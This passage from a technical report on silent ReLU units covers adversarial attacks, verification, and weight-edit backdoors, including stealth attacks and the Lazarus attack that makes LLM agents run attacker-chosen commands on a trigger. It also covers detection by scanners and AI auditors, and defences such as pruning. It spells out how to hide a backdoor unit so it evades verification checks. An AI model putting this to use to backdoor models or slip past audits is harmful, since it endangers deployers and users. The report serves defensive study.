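A switch may then disagree with the unit's actual state. For instance, if the switch for h2 is on while x2 is 0.1, no real input matches that combination. A penalty for such disagreements pushes the input towards the unit's threshold, here by raising x2 towards 0.5. It also pushes the switch back towards the unit's actual state, so the search can drop a target it can't reach.

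On normally trained image classifiers, this method did about as well as PGD. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it succeeded on 27.93% of images and PGD on 4.92%, so a test with PGD alone would have overestimated the network's robustness by 23 percentage points. Yu and Gao compared their method only with PGD and FGSM, and a stronger standard attack might have found some of the same changes in prediction.

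The number of variables grows with the number of units, and each step takes longer:

| Dataset | Variables, PGD | Variables, new method | Time per step compared with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 9,180 | 17 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 23,552 | 13 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 351,232 | 6 times |

The ratio is lowest for ImageNet because Yu and Gao used switches only in the last layer of that network. Their search therefore missed inactive units in earlier layers, as ordinary gradient attacks do.

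### Searching one linear region at a time

Within a single linear region, a solver can find the smallest change that flips the prediction exactly. Starting from (0.9, 0.2), it finds the flip through h1 alone in the starting region, at a distance of 0.4. In the region where h2 is also active, it finds the slightly closer flip that uses both units, even though the gradient at the start doesn't point to it.

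*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) turns this into an attack. It picks random points near the original image and near the best flips found so far, then solves the problem in each point's region. With the paper's settings, it checks at most 1,531 regions per image. Checking every region is impossible because the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. Moving from one region to its neighbour doesn't work well, since the best point in a region usually lies where many regions meet.

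The region search found the smallest possible perturbation for each of 50 MNIST images on two networks with 50 and 65 hidden units. The Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations were on average 3% larger on one network and 7% larger on the other, and about 45% larger in the worst cases.

Croce and Hein also tested 18 larger networks with up to 10,240 hidden units. On 16 of them, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were on average 1.3% to 9% larger than those from the region search. They then reran the region search on 79 images where it had done clearly worse than Carlini–Wagner. Its results kept improving, and after seven runs it had found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner on 24 of those images.

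Each region's problem has one constraint per hidden unit, so solving it also takes more computation as the network grows. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended the method to large networks. They found that accuracy under their attack was similar to or significantly lower than accuracy under PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

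Random points land more often in large regions. This makes the search efficient, but it could easily miss a changed prediction in a very small region, where an attacker might prefer to hide one.

### Exact verification

Mixed-integer programming, which researchers also use to prove that a unit can never switch on, covers all the regions at once. For a unit whose pre-activation z lies between L and U, with L below zero and U above it, the program adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 and requires the activation h to satisfy

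- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z,
- h ≤ U · a,
- h ≤ z − L · (1 − a).

If a is 0, these conditions force h to be zero and z to be at most zero. If a is 1, they force h to equal z. The solver then looks for the smallest input change that flips the prediction, considering both states of every unit.

In the example, h1's pre-activation is never negative on permitted inputs and h3's is never positive, so only h2 needs such a variable. When the solver starts from (0.9, 0.1) and changes only x2, it finds no flip with a = 0 and finds one at x2 = 0.6 with a = 1. It can therefore prove that no change to x2 smaller than 0.5 flips the prediction, which failed attacks could not prove, however many were run.

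With n undecided units there are up to 2^n combinations, or about 10^15 for 50 units. A solver can rule out many of them together, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the exact method took more than 1,000 seconds per image, even though the networks had at most 65 hidden units. The region search took about 2 seconds or less. Croce and Hein wrote their own version of the exact method and acknowledge that it may have been slower than necessary.

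Small networks can still be used to test an attack. If the attack often misses flips that the exact method finds, its failure to find one in a larger network is weak evidence that none exists. But an attack that works on a network of 65 units may still fail on one with a million.

### What a robustness test needs

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested against such attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen defences themselves, all thirteen did worse than the original papers had claimed. Many of the original evaluations had reused attacks designed for other defences, stopped too early, or maximized a loss whose increase did not reliably change the prediction.

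A robustness claim made in 2025 or 2026 therefore needs more than a failed run of PGD. At a minimum, the evaluator should

- adapt the attack to the whole defence, with full access to the network,
- use several random starts and continue until more steps no longer help,
- include attacks that query the network without using its gradients,
- report accuracy as the limit increases, and investigate if it doesn't eventually fall to zero.

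A standard package such as AutoAttack is a useful baseline, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated procedure can replace an adaptive attack.

To check whether an attack missed any silent units, the evaluator can also record which units the attack switched on and compare them with those that some permitted input might activate. If the attack never activated a unit that could switch on, the test has not covered that unit's effect. The evaluator can then try altered slopes, activation switches or a region search aimed at that unit. The smallest input change these methods find that flips the prediction is an upper limit on the network's robustness, and a lower limit requires a proof.

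## Weight edits that hide behaviour in silent units

An attacker who can edit a network's weights can create a weakness instead of searching for one. A backdoor has to leave predictions on normal data intact, so silent units are an obvious place to put it. If a unit contributes nothing on normal data, the attacker can overwrite it without changing those predictions, as long as the new unit is also silent on that data.

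### Overwriting h3 in the example network

In the three-unit network, no permitted input can switch h3 on. Suppose an attacker replaces it with

h3 = max(0, 10·x2 − 2.5)

and changes its outgoing weight from 1 to −2. The score is now

score = h1 − 4·h2 − 2·h3 − 0.5

The new unit switches on when x2 exceeds 0.25. Normal values of x2 are at most 0.2, where the pre-activation is −0.5, so the unit stays off and every normal score is unchanged.

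| Input | New h3 | Original score | Edited score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.26) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The edit changes the prediction at (0.9, 0.3) from class A to class B. Class A is still correct, because in the earlier scenario only readings above 0.3 signal a fault.

The weight edit in the first section changed the bias of h2 instead. That edit also passed every normal test, but it altered the network's behaviour when x2 is above 0.5, where h2 was already active. Overwriting h3 removes no existing behaviour, because h3 had no effect on any permitted input. The large incoming weight of h3 also makes a sharper switch. With x1 at 0.9, the prediction flips at x2 = 0.27, compared with 0.35 for the edited h2. However, a weight of 10 stands out in a network whose other weights are no larger than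 4.

The edit is easy to find by testing outside the normal range. If a tester draws x2 uniformly between 0 and 1, three quarters of the samples activate the new unit. But in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, even wide-ranging tests can miss such a unit.

### A unit that responds to one trigger

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, work out how likely such an edit is to escape notice. They divide the network into two parts. The first turns an input into n features, which are the activations of some hidden layer, and the second turns the features into a decision. The attacker adds one unit to the second part, which changes an output by

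D · max(0, w·x − b)

Here x is the list of features, w holds the unit's weights, b is its threshold and D sets the size of its effect.

The owner keeps a secret verification set of M inputs and the original network's outputs for them. A stealth attack succeeds if the edit changes the output by at most ε on all M inputs and by at least Δ on the attacker's trigger. If the edit uses a ReLU unit that is silent on the whole verification set, ε can be exactly zero, and the owner finds no difference in the outputs.

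To see where the threshold goes, we rescale the features so that every input in the verification set has a feature vector of length at most 1. The attacker needs only an estimate of this scale, not the inputs themselves. The trigger's feature vector has length δ, and the unit's weights point in the same direction. The unit's response to any other input therefore depends on how far that input's features extend in the trigger's direction.

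The threshold lies halfway between γδ and δ, where γ is slightly below 1. With δ = 1/3 and γ = 0.9, the trigger extends 0.333 in its own direction and the unit switches on above 0.317. The theorem uses a slightly stricter cutoff, t = γδ, which is 0.3. If no input in the verification set extends further than t in the trigger's direction, the unit stays off for the whole set.

### The chance that a check reveals the edit

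The attacker picks the trigger's direction at random, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to a given vector. With 1,000 features, a vector of length 1 typically extends only about 0.03 in that direction. The chance that it extends further than t is at most

exp(−n·t²/2)

For n = 1000 and t = 0.3, this is e^(−45), or about 3 × 10^−20. The chance that at least one of 10,000 checks activates the unit is at most 10,000 times as large, or about 3 × 10^−16.

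The theorem by Tyukin and colleagues gives a more exact version. If the attacker can find an input whose features match the chosen direction perfectly, the attack succeeds with probability at least

1 − M · Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ(n/2 + 1/2)) · (1 − t²)^((n−1)/2) / t

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For small t, the power of (1 − t²) is close to the exponential above.

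The simple bound on the risk of discovery grows in proportion to the number of checks but shrinks exponentially with the number of features. In the example with 1,000 features, it rules out a likely discovery unless the owner runs at least about 3 × 10^19 checks.

Attackers can also improve their odds by raising t. With 10,000 checks and t = 0.3, the simple bound guarantees a 99% chance of success if there are at least about 310 features. With t = 0.9, about 35 features are enough. Tyukin and colleagues point out that, for any fixed number of features, the chance of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1 if δ and γ are close enough to 1 and the match is precise enough. But raising γ moves the threshold closer to the trigger, so the unit needs larger weights to produce the same effect. The weights grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 requires weights about ten times as large as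 γ = 0.9 does. These larger weights can make the edit easier to find by inspection, even though the higher γ makes it harder to find by testing.

### Why real features weaken the guarantee

The only random choice in this theorem is the trigger's direction, so it doesn't matter how the verification inputs cluster. The difficulty for the attacker is finding a real input whose features point in the chosen direction, since real features don't point in every direction.

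Features after a ReLU layer are never negative, and most are zero for any given input. In a CIFAR-10 classifier that Tyukin and colleagues tested, an average of only 9 of the 128 features were nonzero. They used δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so t was 0.45. If all 128 dimensions were available, the simple bound would limit the risk of discovery to 0.24% over 1,000 checks. With only 9 dimensions, the bound is 40% for a single check, which is too high to be useful.

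Features from different inputs also tend to point in similar directions. As noted earlier, two unrelated inputs to a very wide random ReLU layer have features with a cosine of about 0.32. If both feature vectors have length 1, each has a component greater than 0.3 along the other. Subtracting a typical input's features from both vectors removes part of this overlap. Tyukin and colleagues prove the same bound for a version that subtracts the features of a chosen input, and they use that version in their experiments.

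The attacker's precision also matters. It is measured by α, the distance between the trigger's actual features and the intended ones, relative to δ. Tyukin and colleagues calculated the guaranteed chance of success for 200 features, 2,500 checks and t = 0.3. They compared the first theorem with another that makes an extra assumption about the verification set.

| Error α | Guarantee for any verification set | Guarantee if features are well spread |
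|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | None | 88.6% |
| 20% | None | 14.8% |

The extra assumption is strong. It requires the verification inputs to be random draws whose features lie in a ball and do not concentrate in any small part of it. With the constants used for the table, the probability that an input's features fall within any given ball of half that radius must be at most about 6 × 10^−59. Pictures of the same digit usually have similar features, so a trained classifier is unlikely to satisfy this condition. The high percentages in the last column are therefore not predictions for real networks.

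The theorems explain why a wide layer gives an attacker so much freedom, but how often the attack works on a particular network has to be measured experimentally.

### Stealth attacks on trained classifiers

Tyukin and colleagues tried 20 attacks in each of several settings. The MNIST networks had 200 features, and the verification set contained 99% of 2,500 test images. The CIFAR-10 verification set contained 1,000 images. In some tests the attackers added a unit, and in others they replaced the existing unit with the smallest outgoing weights.

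| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| MNIST, added unit | 20 of 20 |
| MNIST, replaced unit | 17 of 20 |
| MNIST with fewer feature dimensions, added unit | 10 of 20 |
| MNIST with fewer feature dimensions, replaced unit | 8 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, added unit | 13 of 20 |

In each of the seven failures on CIFAR-10, at least one verification image activated the new unit. The tests with fewer feature dimensions kept only 30% of the main directions in which the features varied. Doubling δ to 2/3 in these tests brought the success rates back to 20 and 17 out of 20. This agrees with the theory, in which fewer dimensions make discovery more likely and a larger t makes it less likely.

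Replacing a unit is harder than adding one because removing the old unit may change the network's predictions. But the change is less noticeable because the layer stays the same size. In a late layer of the CIFAR-10 network, Tyukin and colleagues found that they could individually remove 85 of the 128 units without changing the network's performance on the verification set. Removing any one of the others changed fewer than 3% of the network's responses.

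Wide layers had more dispensable units. The researchers trained 100 MNIST networks for each of five layer widths and removed the units with the smallest outgoing weights. In layers of 400 units, removing one of these had no effect on the verification set in over 90% of cases. In layers of 10 units, removal had no effect in over 60% of cases, but it did more damage when it had one.

The triggers were altered versions of ordinary images. They looked very similar to the originals on CIFAR-10, but the changes were noticeable on MNIST. The unedited MNIST networks gave 14 of 20 trigger images the same label as the original image. In most cases, then, the trigger wasn't already an adversarial example, and the attacker could choose the class the edited network would predict for it.

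The networks were small, and the attacks treated pixels as real numbers, whereas ordinary image files round each pixel to one of 256 levels. With γ = 0.9, the trigger is only about 5% above the threshold, so rounding could conceivably push it below. Tyukin and colleagues leave open how numerical precision affects the attacks.

### A trigger that works on any image

The unit in a stealth attack responds to one prepared input and to inputs with very similar features. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible attack, in which a small pattern is meant to make the network predict the attacker's class for any image that contains it. Networks can learn such backdoors from poisoned training data, but this method needs no data or retraining and leaves the architecture unchanged.

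The attacker takes over one unit in each layer to form a path from the input to the output. The first unit responds to the pattern, and the later ones amplify its signal and pass it to the chosen class. Cao and colleagues report that the attack always succeeded, with negligible loss of accuracy, and evaded six existing defences.

They also claim to prove that several kinds of defence can neither detect nor remove the backdoor, under what they call mild assumptions. The behaviour of silent units partly explains why. If no clean image activates the first unit, the path carries no signal on clean data, so the edited network gives the same outputs as the original with those units deleted. Comparing outputs on clean images therefore can't distinguish the two. Retraining on clean images doesn't help much either, because the first unit gets no gradient from them, though weight decay could slowly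 shrink its weights.

Both arguments fail if some clean images do activate the unit. The claimed proofs also cover only particular defences, and someone can examine the weights directly without activating the unit.

### Spare units in language models

Current language models use gated units, so an attacker can't rely on exact silence and has to look for units that make little difference. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft, whose search for such units was described earlier, call them dormant, and this report calls them a non-influential group.

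They measured influence with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next token and q is the probability after the researchers clamp the units' gates to zero, then

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Shifting an even choice between two tokens to 52% and 48% gives a KL of about 0.0008.

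With 128 units clamped together, the mean KL stayed below 0.001 in both Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Qwen3.6-27B on normal inputs that were not used to choose the units. By Pinsker's inequality, the average shift in probability is at most √(KL/2), which is about 2.2 percentage points for a mean KL of 0.001.

The last feed-forward layer of the smaller model has more than 12,000 units, so 128 is only about 1% of them. Zeng and colleagues' attack needs far fewer, roughly one for each token the attacker wants the model to produce. Attackers are therefore unlikely to run out of spare units.

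Predictions can change a lot on a few inputs even when the average change is small, and a unit that hardly matters in these tests may matter for a task they left out. Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an edit can produce the attacker's output while keeping predictions close to the original on a specified set of normal inputs. The average shift in probability is then at most √(κ/2) plus a margin as small as the attacker likes, where κ is the mean KL divergence from clamping. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside that set.

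One condition is that a linear rule can separate contexts with the trigger from all others, based on the model's internal state. To test whether this is plausible, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the inputs to the last feed-forward layer. In one setting, these classifiers were highly accurate on new tasks after training on few examples. But they also did better than chance on text that stopped before the trigger, so they had partly learned to recognize the surrounding situation.

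### Success rates and side effects

The attack, which Zeng and colleagues call Lazarus, targets AI agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out the commands the models write. When the trigger appears in the text an agent is processing, the edited units make the model write a short command chosen by the attacker. Even a short command can do serious damage if the agent has wide permissions.

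The next table shows the results for one type of trigger. Leakage means that the model produced the attacker's command without the trigger.

| Model | Edited units | Examples used to prepare the edit | Success | Leakage | Mean KL on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None seen | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None seen | 0.0022 |
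| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None seen | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None seen | 0.0024 |

The attack already worked almost every time on the smaller model, so extra examples mainly reduced the side effects. For the larger model, they mainly made the attack more reliable. The paper's summary calls Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's success rate of 51% to 83.7%.

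The researchers found no leakage in 2,169 recorded runs of the smaller model without the trigger. By the 3/N rule, however, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% per run. At that rate, an agent that completes 10,000 tasks would produce the command about 14 times without the trigger, any of which could expose the backdoor.

A more important limitation is that Zeng and colleagues measured the success rates on recorded runs, giving the model the correct earlier part of the command when it predicted each token. An agent acting freely has to produce the whole command itself, in a format that its software accepts. In a separate test, one edit to Qwen3.6-27B had to work with several formats. The edited model produced the complete command in 75% and 26% of cases for two formats used to prepare the edit, and in 40% for a format not used to prepare it.

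Two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B, one for each type of trigger, showed little sign of the edit when compared with the original on ordinary benchmarks.

| Version | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, first trigger type | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.1% |
| Edited, second trigger type | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.1% |

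On Terminal-Bench, the edited model completed 37 of 88 tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each version had one attempt per task, so the difference could easily be chance. An owner who had never tested the original model would have no reason to find a score of 42.1% suspicious.

According to Zeng and colleagues, the basic idea came from Claude Code, a programming agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, which found in February 2026 that one could edit such units individually and chain them together. The researchers then spent months developing the method and testing it on several models. They conclude that AI assistants make such attacks easier to engineer.

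### Finding the edit in the weights

The edits leave traces in the weights even when the outputs look normal. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that needs neither the trigger nor a copy of the original model. It takes five measurements from the last feed-forward layer, such as whether a unit's weights are unusually large or small for that layer and whether its output points towards a particular token. A simple statistical model then uses these measurements to estimate the probability that someone has edited the file.

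The dataset contained 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The detector was fitted on 151 of these and tested on the other 66. It flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones. The two measurements based only on the size of the weights found just as many edited checkpoints, but wrongly flagged 32.3% of the unedited ones.

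The percentages come from a small test, in which the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones. The true detection rate could plausibly be between 77% and 98%, and the false-positive rate between 2% and 26%. All the edited checkpoints were variants of the same three models, made with the same method, and the researchers divided them at random between fitting and testing. The result therefore doesn't show how well the detector would work on an unfamiliar model or a different kind of edit.

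False alarms would be a serious problem for a website that hosts many models. If 1 in 1,000 uploads contained such an edit, then among 100,000 uploads the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited files and about 9,700 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged files would contain a backdoor, so the detector could at best be used to select files for closer inspection.

The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect every checkpoint. Each model had up to two hours per checkpoint and could run it as well as read its weights.

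| Auditor | Edited: flagged | Edited: called clean | Clean: wrongly flagged | Clean: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Both auditors rarely flagged clean files, so within this test an alarm from either is strong evidence of an edit. GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits but never confirmed that a clean file was clean. Claude Opus 5.5 gave clear answers but approved 47 of the 114 edited checkpoints, so its approval is fairly weak evidence that a file is safe.

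Comparing a file with the original weights should work better than scanning it alone, because this kind of edit changes a few units a lot, whereas further training usually changes many weights slightly. In the example network, a comparison would show that all the changes are in h3. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told readers of Microsoft's announcement that reliable detection requires such a comparison. The detector's 91.4% is a result for the harder case, in which no trusted original is available.

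### Access and the practitioners' objections

To make any of these edits, the attacker must change the stored weights before the owner deploys them. A supplier of modified models or an employee with write access could do this. Help Net Security reports that, according to Microsoft, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide the same access, so a company that builds its own models is also exposed. For Lazarus, the attacker doesn't need to control the agent's software or instructions, but the trigger must still reach the agent.

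Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that companies should prepare for backdoors but that Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He objected that Microsoft recommended AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also argued that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed an edit to evade it.

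The first complaint seems to be about Microsoft's announcement, because the research paper does give detection and false-positive rates. The second is harder to answer, because Zeng and colleagues tested their detector only on the kind of edit they had studied, and they acknowledge that tests on other kinds are still needed. Many defences against adversarial examples failed once someone designed an attack for them, which suggests that Kirkwood's caution is justified.

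Gabrielle Hempel, a security operations strategist at the same company, found the research concerning but the underlying problem familiar, because other software can also pass its tests and still contain malicious functions. She thinks the greater danger is that companies let AI models run commands and handle sensitive information. Microsoft's advice partly reflects this concern. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions, running its code in isolation and requiring human approval for risky actions, all of which can reduce the damage from an undetected backdoor.

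Zeng and colleagues also recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a recipient check who signed a model file and whether it has changed since. Signatures would expose tampering during storage or delivery, but not an edit that an employee made before the company signed the file.

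## Finding and removing silent units that carry hidden behaviour

A company that receives a trained network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust can try to remove any backdoor by deleting the units that do nothing on normal data. This should work without hurting accuracy if the backdoor is in those units, but it may be elsewhere, and some of the silent units may be useful.

### Pruning quiet units

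Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, trained three networks on partly poisoned data. The face recognizer misidentified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. The speech recognizer misclassified digits when the recording contained a certain noise, and the traffic sign detector misclassified signs that had a sticky note on them. In the face and speech networks, inputs with these triggers activated units that were quiet on clean inputs. Earlier researchers had found the same for traffic signs.

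The pruning defence runs clean data through the network, records each unit's average activation and deletes units one by one, starting with the least active. Liu and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer, where a unit means a whole channel. The deletions went through roughly three phases:

- At first, pruning deletes units that neither clean inputs nor triggered inputs activate, and nothing changes.
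- It then reaches units that only triggered inputs activate. The backdoor weakens while accuracy on clean data stays the same.
- Finally it reaches units that clean inputs use. Accuracy falls, and the defender stops.

The backdoors failed only after pruning had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has failed, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

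An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into units that clean inputs also activate. When Liu and colleagues tested such an attack on the face recognizer, pruning did not remove the backdoor until accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%.

They therefore added fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data. Pruning deletes backdoor units that are silent on clean data, which fine-tuning alone would leave unchanged because they get no gradient. Pruning misses a backdoor that shares units with normal behaviour, but fine-tuning can change those units because clean data activates them. The table shows how often the original attacks succeeded. They stopped pruning once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

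| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Against the attacker who expected pruning, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and to 36.6% for traffic signs. It never lowered accuracy on clean data by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign rate is higher partly because any wrong label counted as a success there.

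The missing-gradient explanation fits the traffic sign network well but not the face network, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor. Clean faces may have weakly activated the backdoor units, or fine-tuning may have changed the earlier layers that feed them.

### Later tests of pruning

These figures are from 2018 and cover three backdoors in convolutional ReLU networks. Pruning has done less well in recent tests. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), no pruning threshold gave an acceptable result on any of the object detectors tested. Attack success fell below 50% on three detectors, but only at thresholds above 50% to 70%, where the detectors had largely stopped working. One group of attacks succeeded more often as pruning increased.

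Other kinds of network show a similar trade-off. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) applied Fine-Pruning to a network that generates molecules. With 10% of the network pruned, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Pruning 30% reduced this to 54%, but the share of valid molecules in normal use also fell to 86%. *CatBack* (2025) pruned up to 90% of the feed-forward units in two transformers for tabular data. This removed the backdoor from one of the transformers on small two-class datasets, but not on a large dataset.

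Most of these results come from researchers promoting an attack or a rival defence, who had little reason to tune pruning carefully. But a plausible common cause of the failures is that many backdoors aren't confined to quiet units. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports that one backdoor kept working until pruning had deleted nearly all 512 filters in a layer, and that another pruning defence, which had stopped older attacks, found almost nothing to delete.

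Sensitivity-based pruning ranks parts of the network by their effect on the loss instead of their activity. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested a gradient-based version on a model that classifies film reviews. A backdoor called HiddenKiller still flipped the labels of 31.71% of triggered reviews after pruning, compared with 41.73% after fine-tuning alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.61% and 91.94% respectively.

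*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that pruning methods often fail to identify the parameters responsible for a backdoor, and that defences based on fine-tuning generally perform better. It suggests that pruning can still be useful when the defender has little clean data. The proposed method learns a mask that selects which parameters to remove. Applying the mask should remove the backdoor, while applying its inverse should preserve it. The second condition guards against a mask that stops the backdoor only by damaging the whole network.

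### Triggers that use ordinary parts of a language model

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch to another language when they read a trigger. It listed the ten attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in representing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). Deleting those shared heads would probably damage the model's normal command of languages.

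A part that reacts to the trigger may also have no control over the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of such models into features. Features in the attention and feed-forward layers detected the trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them rarely stopped the language switch. Ablating features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, could stop it. Removing a unit that is silent on all normal text and fires on every trigger may therefore leave the hidden behaviour in place.

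### Silent units that serve rare inputs

The edited three-unit network from the previous section shows why pruning by activity is risky. On normal data, h2 and the attacker's new backdoor unit, h3, both output exactly zero, so pruning by activity can't distinguish them and deletes both. Accuracy on normal data doesn't change, but h2 helps detect real faults. Without the two units, the score at (0.9, 0.7) is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the network predicts class A although the sensor reading indicates a fault.

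Real networks contain such units too. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, looked for units that stayed on or stayed off for the whole training set. These made up 32% of units in MNIST classifiers and about 41% or 42% in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. Between 0.6% and 1.2% of these stable units changed state on the test images. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so unusual but legitimate inputs could well activate more.

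Overall accuracy can hide the damage pruning does to particular classes. Serra and colleagues cite earlier findings that pruning reduces accuracy much more on some classes than on others, and that it most affects inputs that were already difficult for the original network. A defender who deletes units until average accuracy falls by 4% may therefore lose most of the accuracy on one rare class.

### Units that can go with certainty

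Some silent units are safe to delete because no permitted input can activate them. The original h3 is one, since its pre-activation never rises above −1. In a first layer whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound on a unit's pre-activation is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights. For the edited h3, this bound is −2.5 + 10 = 7.5, so the edited unit has to stay, as does h2.

Silent units are harder to identify in later layers because the inputs to those layers depend on one another. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two first-layer units output x and 1 − x. A second-layer unit adds them and subtracts 1.5. The two inputs always add up to 1, so the unit's pre-activation is always −0.5 and it never switches on. If we bound each input separately, we get an upper bound of 0.5, because each can reach 1, so we can't rule out that the unit switches on. The mixed-integer programs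 described earlier account for such dependencies.

In 2020, Serra and colleagues tried removing such units from MNIST networks with two hidden layers. Each row below is an average over 31 networks with 100 units per layer. The ℓ1 penalty is a term commonly added to the loss to discourage large weights.

| ℓ1 penalty | Test accuracy | Units removed, of 200 | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0 | 385 seconds |
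| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 456 seconds |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 421 seconds |

Networks trained without the penalty had no silent units to remove. The penalty makes a unit's weights tiny compared with its bias, so a negative bias can keep the unit off for any input. A small penalty also slightly improved accuracy.

The 2020 method solved a separate problem for each unit. In 2021, Serra and colleagues replaced these problems with a single search. It starts with a list of units that were always off or always on across the training data. The solver looks for a permitted input that puts as many of these units as possible into the opposite state, removes those units from the list, and repeats. When it proves that no permitted input can switch any of the remaining units, those units are fixed in their states. In the original example network, the single input (0, 1) switches h1 off and h2 on,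 and the solver then proves that h3 can't be activated.

On CIFAR-10, this method was 183 times faster than the older one at the median. It handled networks with two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100, and the researchers stopped enlarging the networks when most MNIST runs exceeded three hours. They state that the method doesn't apply to very large networks. The language models from the previous section are far larger, and their gated units seldom output exactly zero anyway.

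The proof also depends on which inputs are permitted. Serra and colleagues tried a narrower set for MNIST, requiring the pixel values to add up to between 15 and 320 instead of between 0 and 784. This shortened the search, but the resulting guarantee does not hold if the system accepts a brighter image.

A working backdoor needs some permitted input that activates it, so the units it depends on can't be proven permanently silent. Lossless removal therefore doesn't remove an existing backdoor, though it does remove spare units that an attacker might later overwrite. It can also give a security tester a list of units that were silent on the data but can be activated, with an input that activates each one.

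### Trying to activate every unit

Coverage testing applies the same idea without proofs. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, popularized neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input activates. It resembles code coverage in ordinary software, where testers check that their tests run every line.

High coverage does not guarantee that a network is safe. In the original example network, the input (0.9, 0.55) activates h1 and h2, the only units that any input can activate. But the score is 0.2 and the prediction is still class A, so this test misses the flip at x2 = 0.6. How strongly a unit fires can matter as much as whether it fires, and Liu and colleagues note that ReLU lets an attacker encode a backdoor in the strength of an activation.

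Their attack on pruning is also evidence against relying on coverage. In that face recognizer, clean and triggered faces activated the same units, so clean test images would have covered the units involved without revealing the backdoor. A tester trying to raise coverage would have worked on the other units, about 84% of the layer, which stayed off for both kinds of image and had no part in the backdoor.

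Testers also need to know the right answer for the inputs they generate. If a search finds that x2 = 0.7 changes the prediction to class B, only someone who knows what the sensor measures can judge whether that is an error. DeepXplore works around this by searching for inputs on which several networks built for the same task disagree. A disagreement is a reason to investigate, but the network that differs from the rest may be the only one that handles the rare case correctly.

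### Adding noise inside the network

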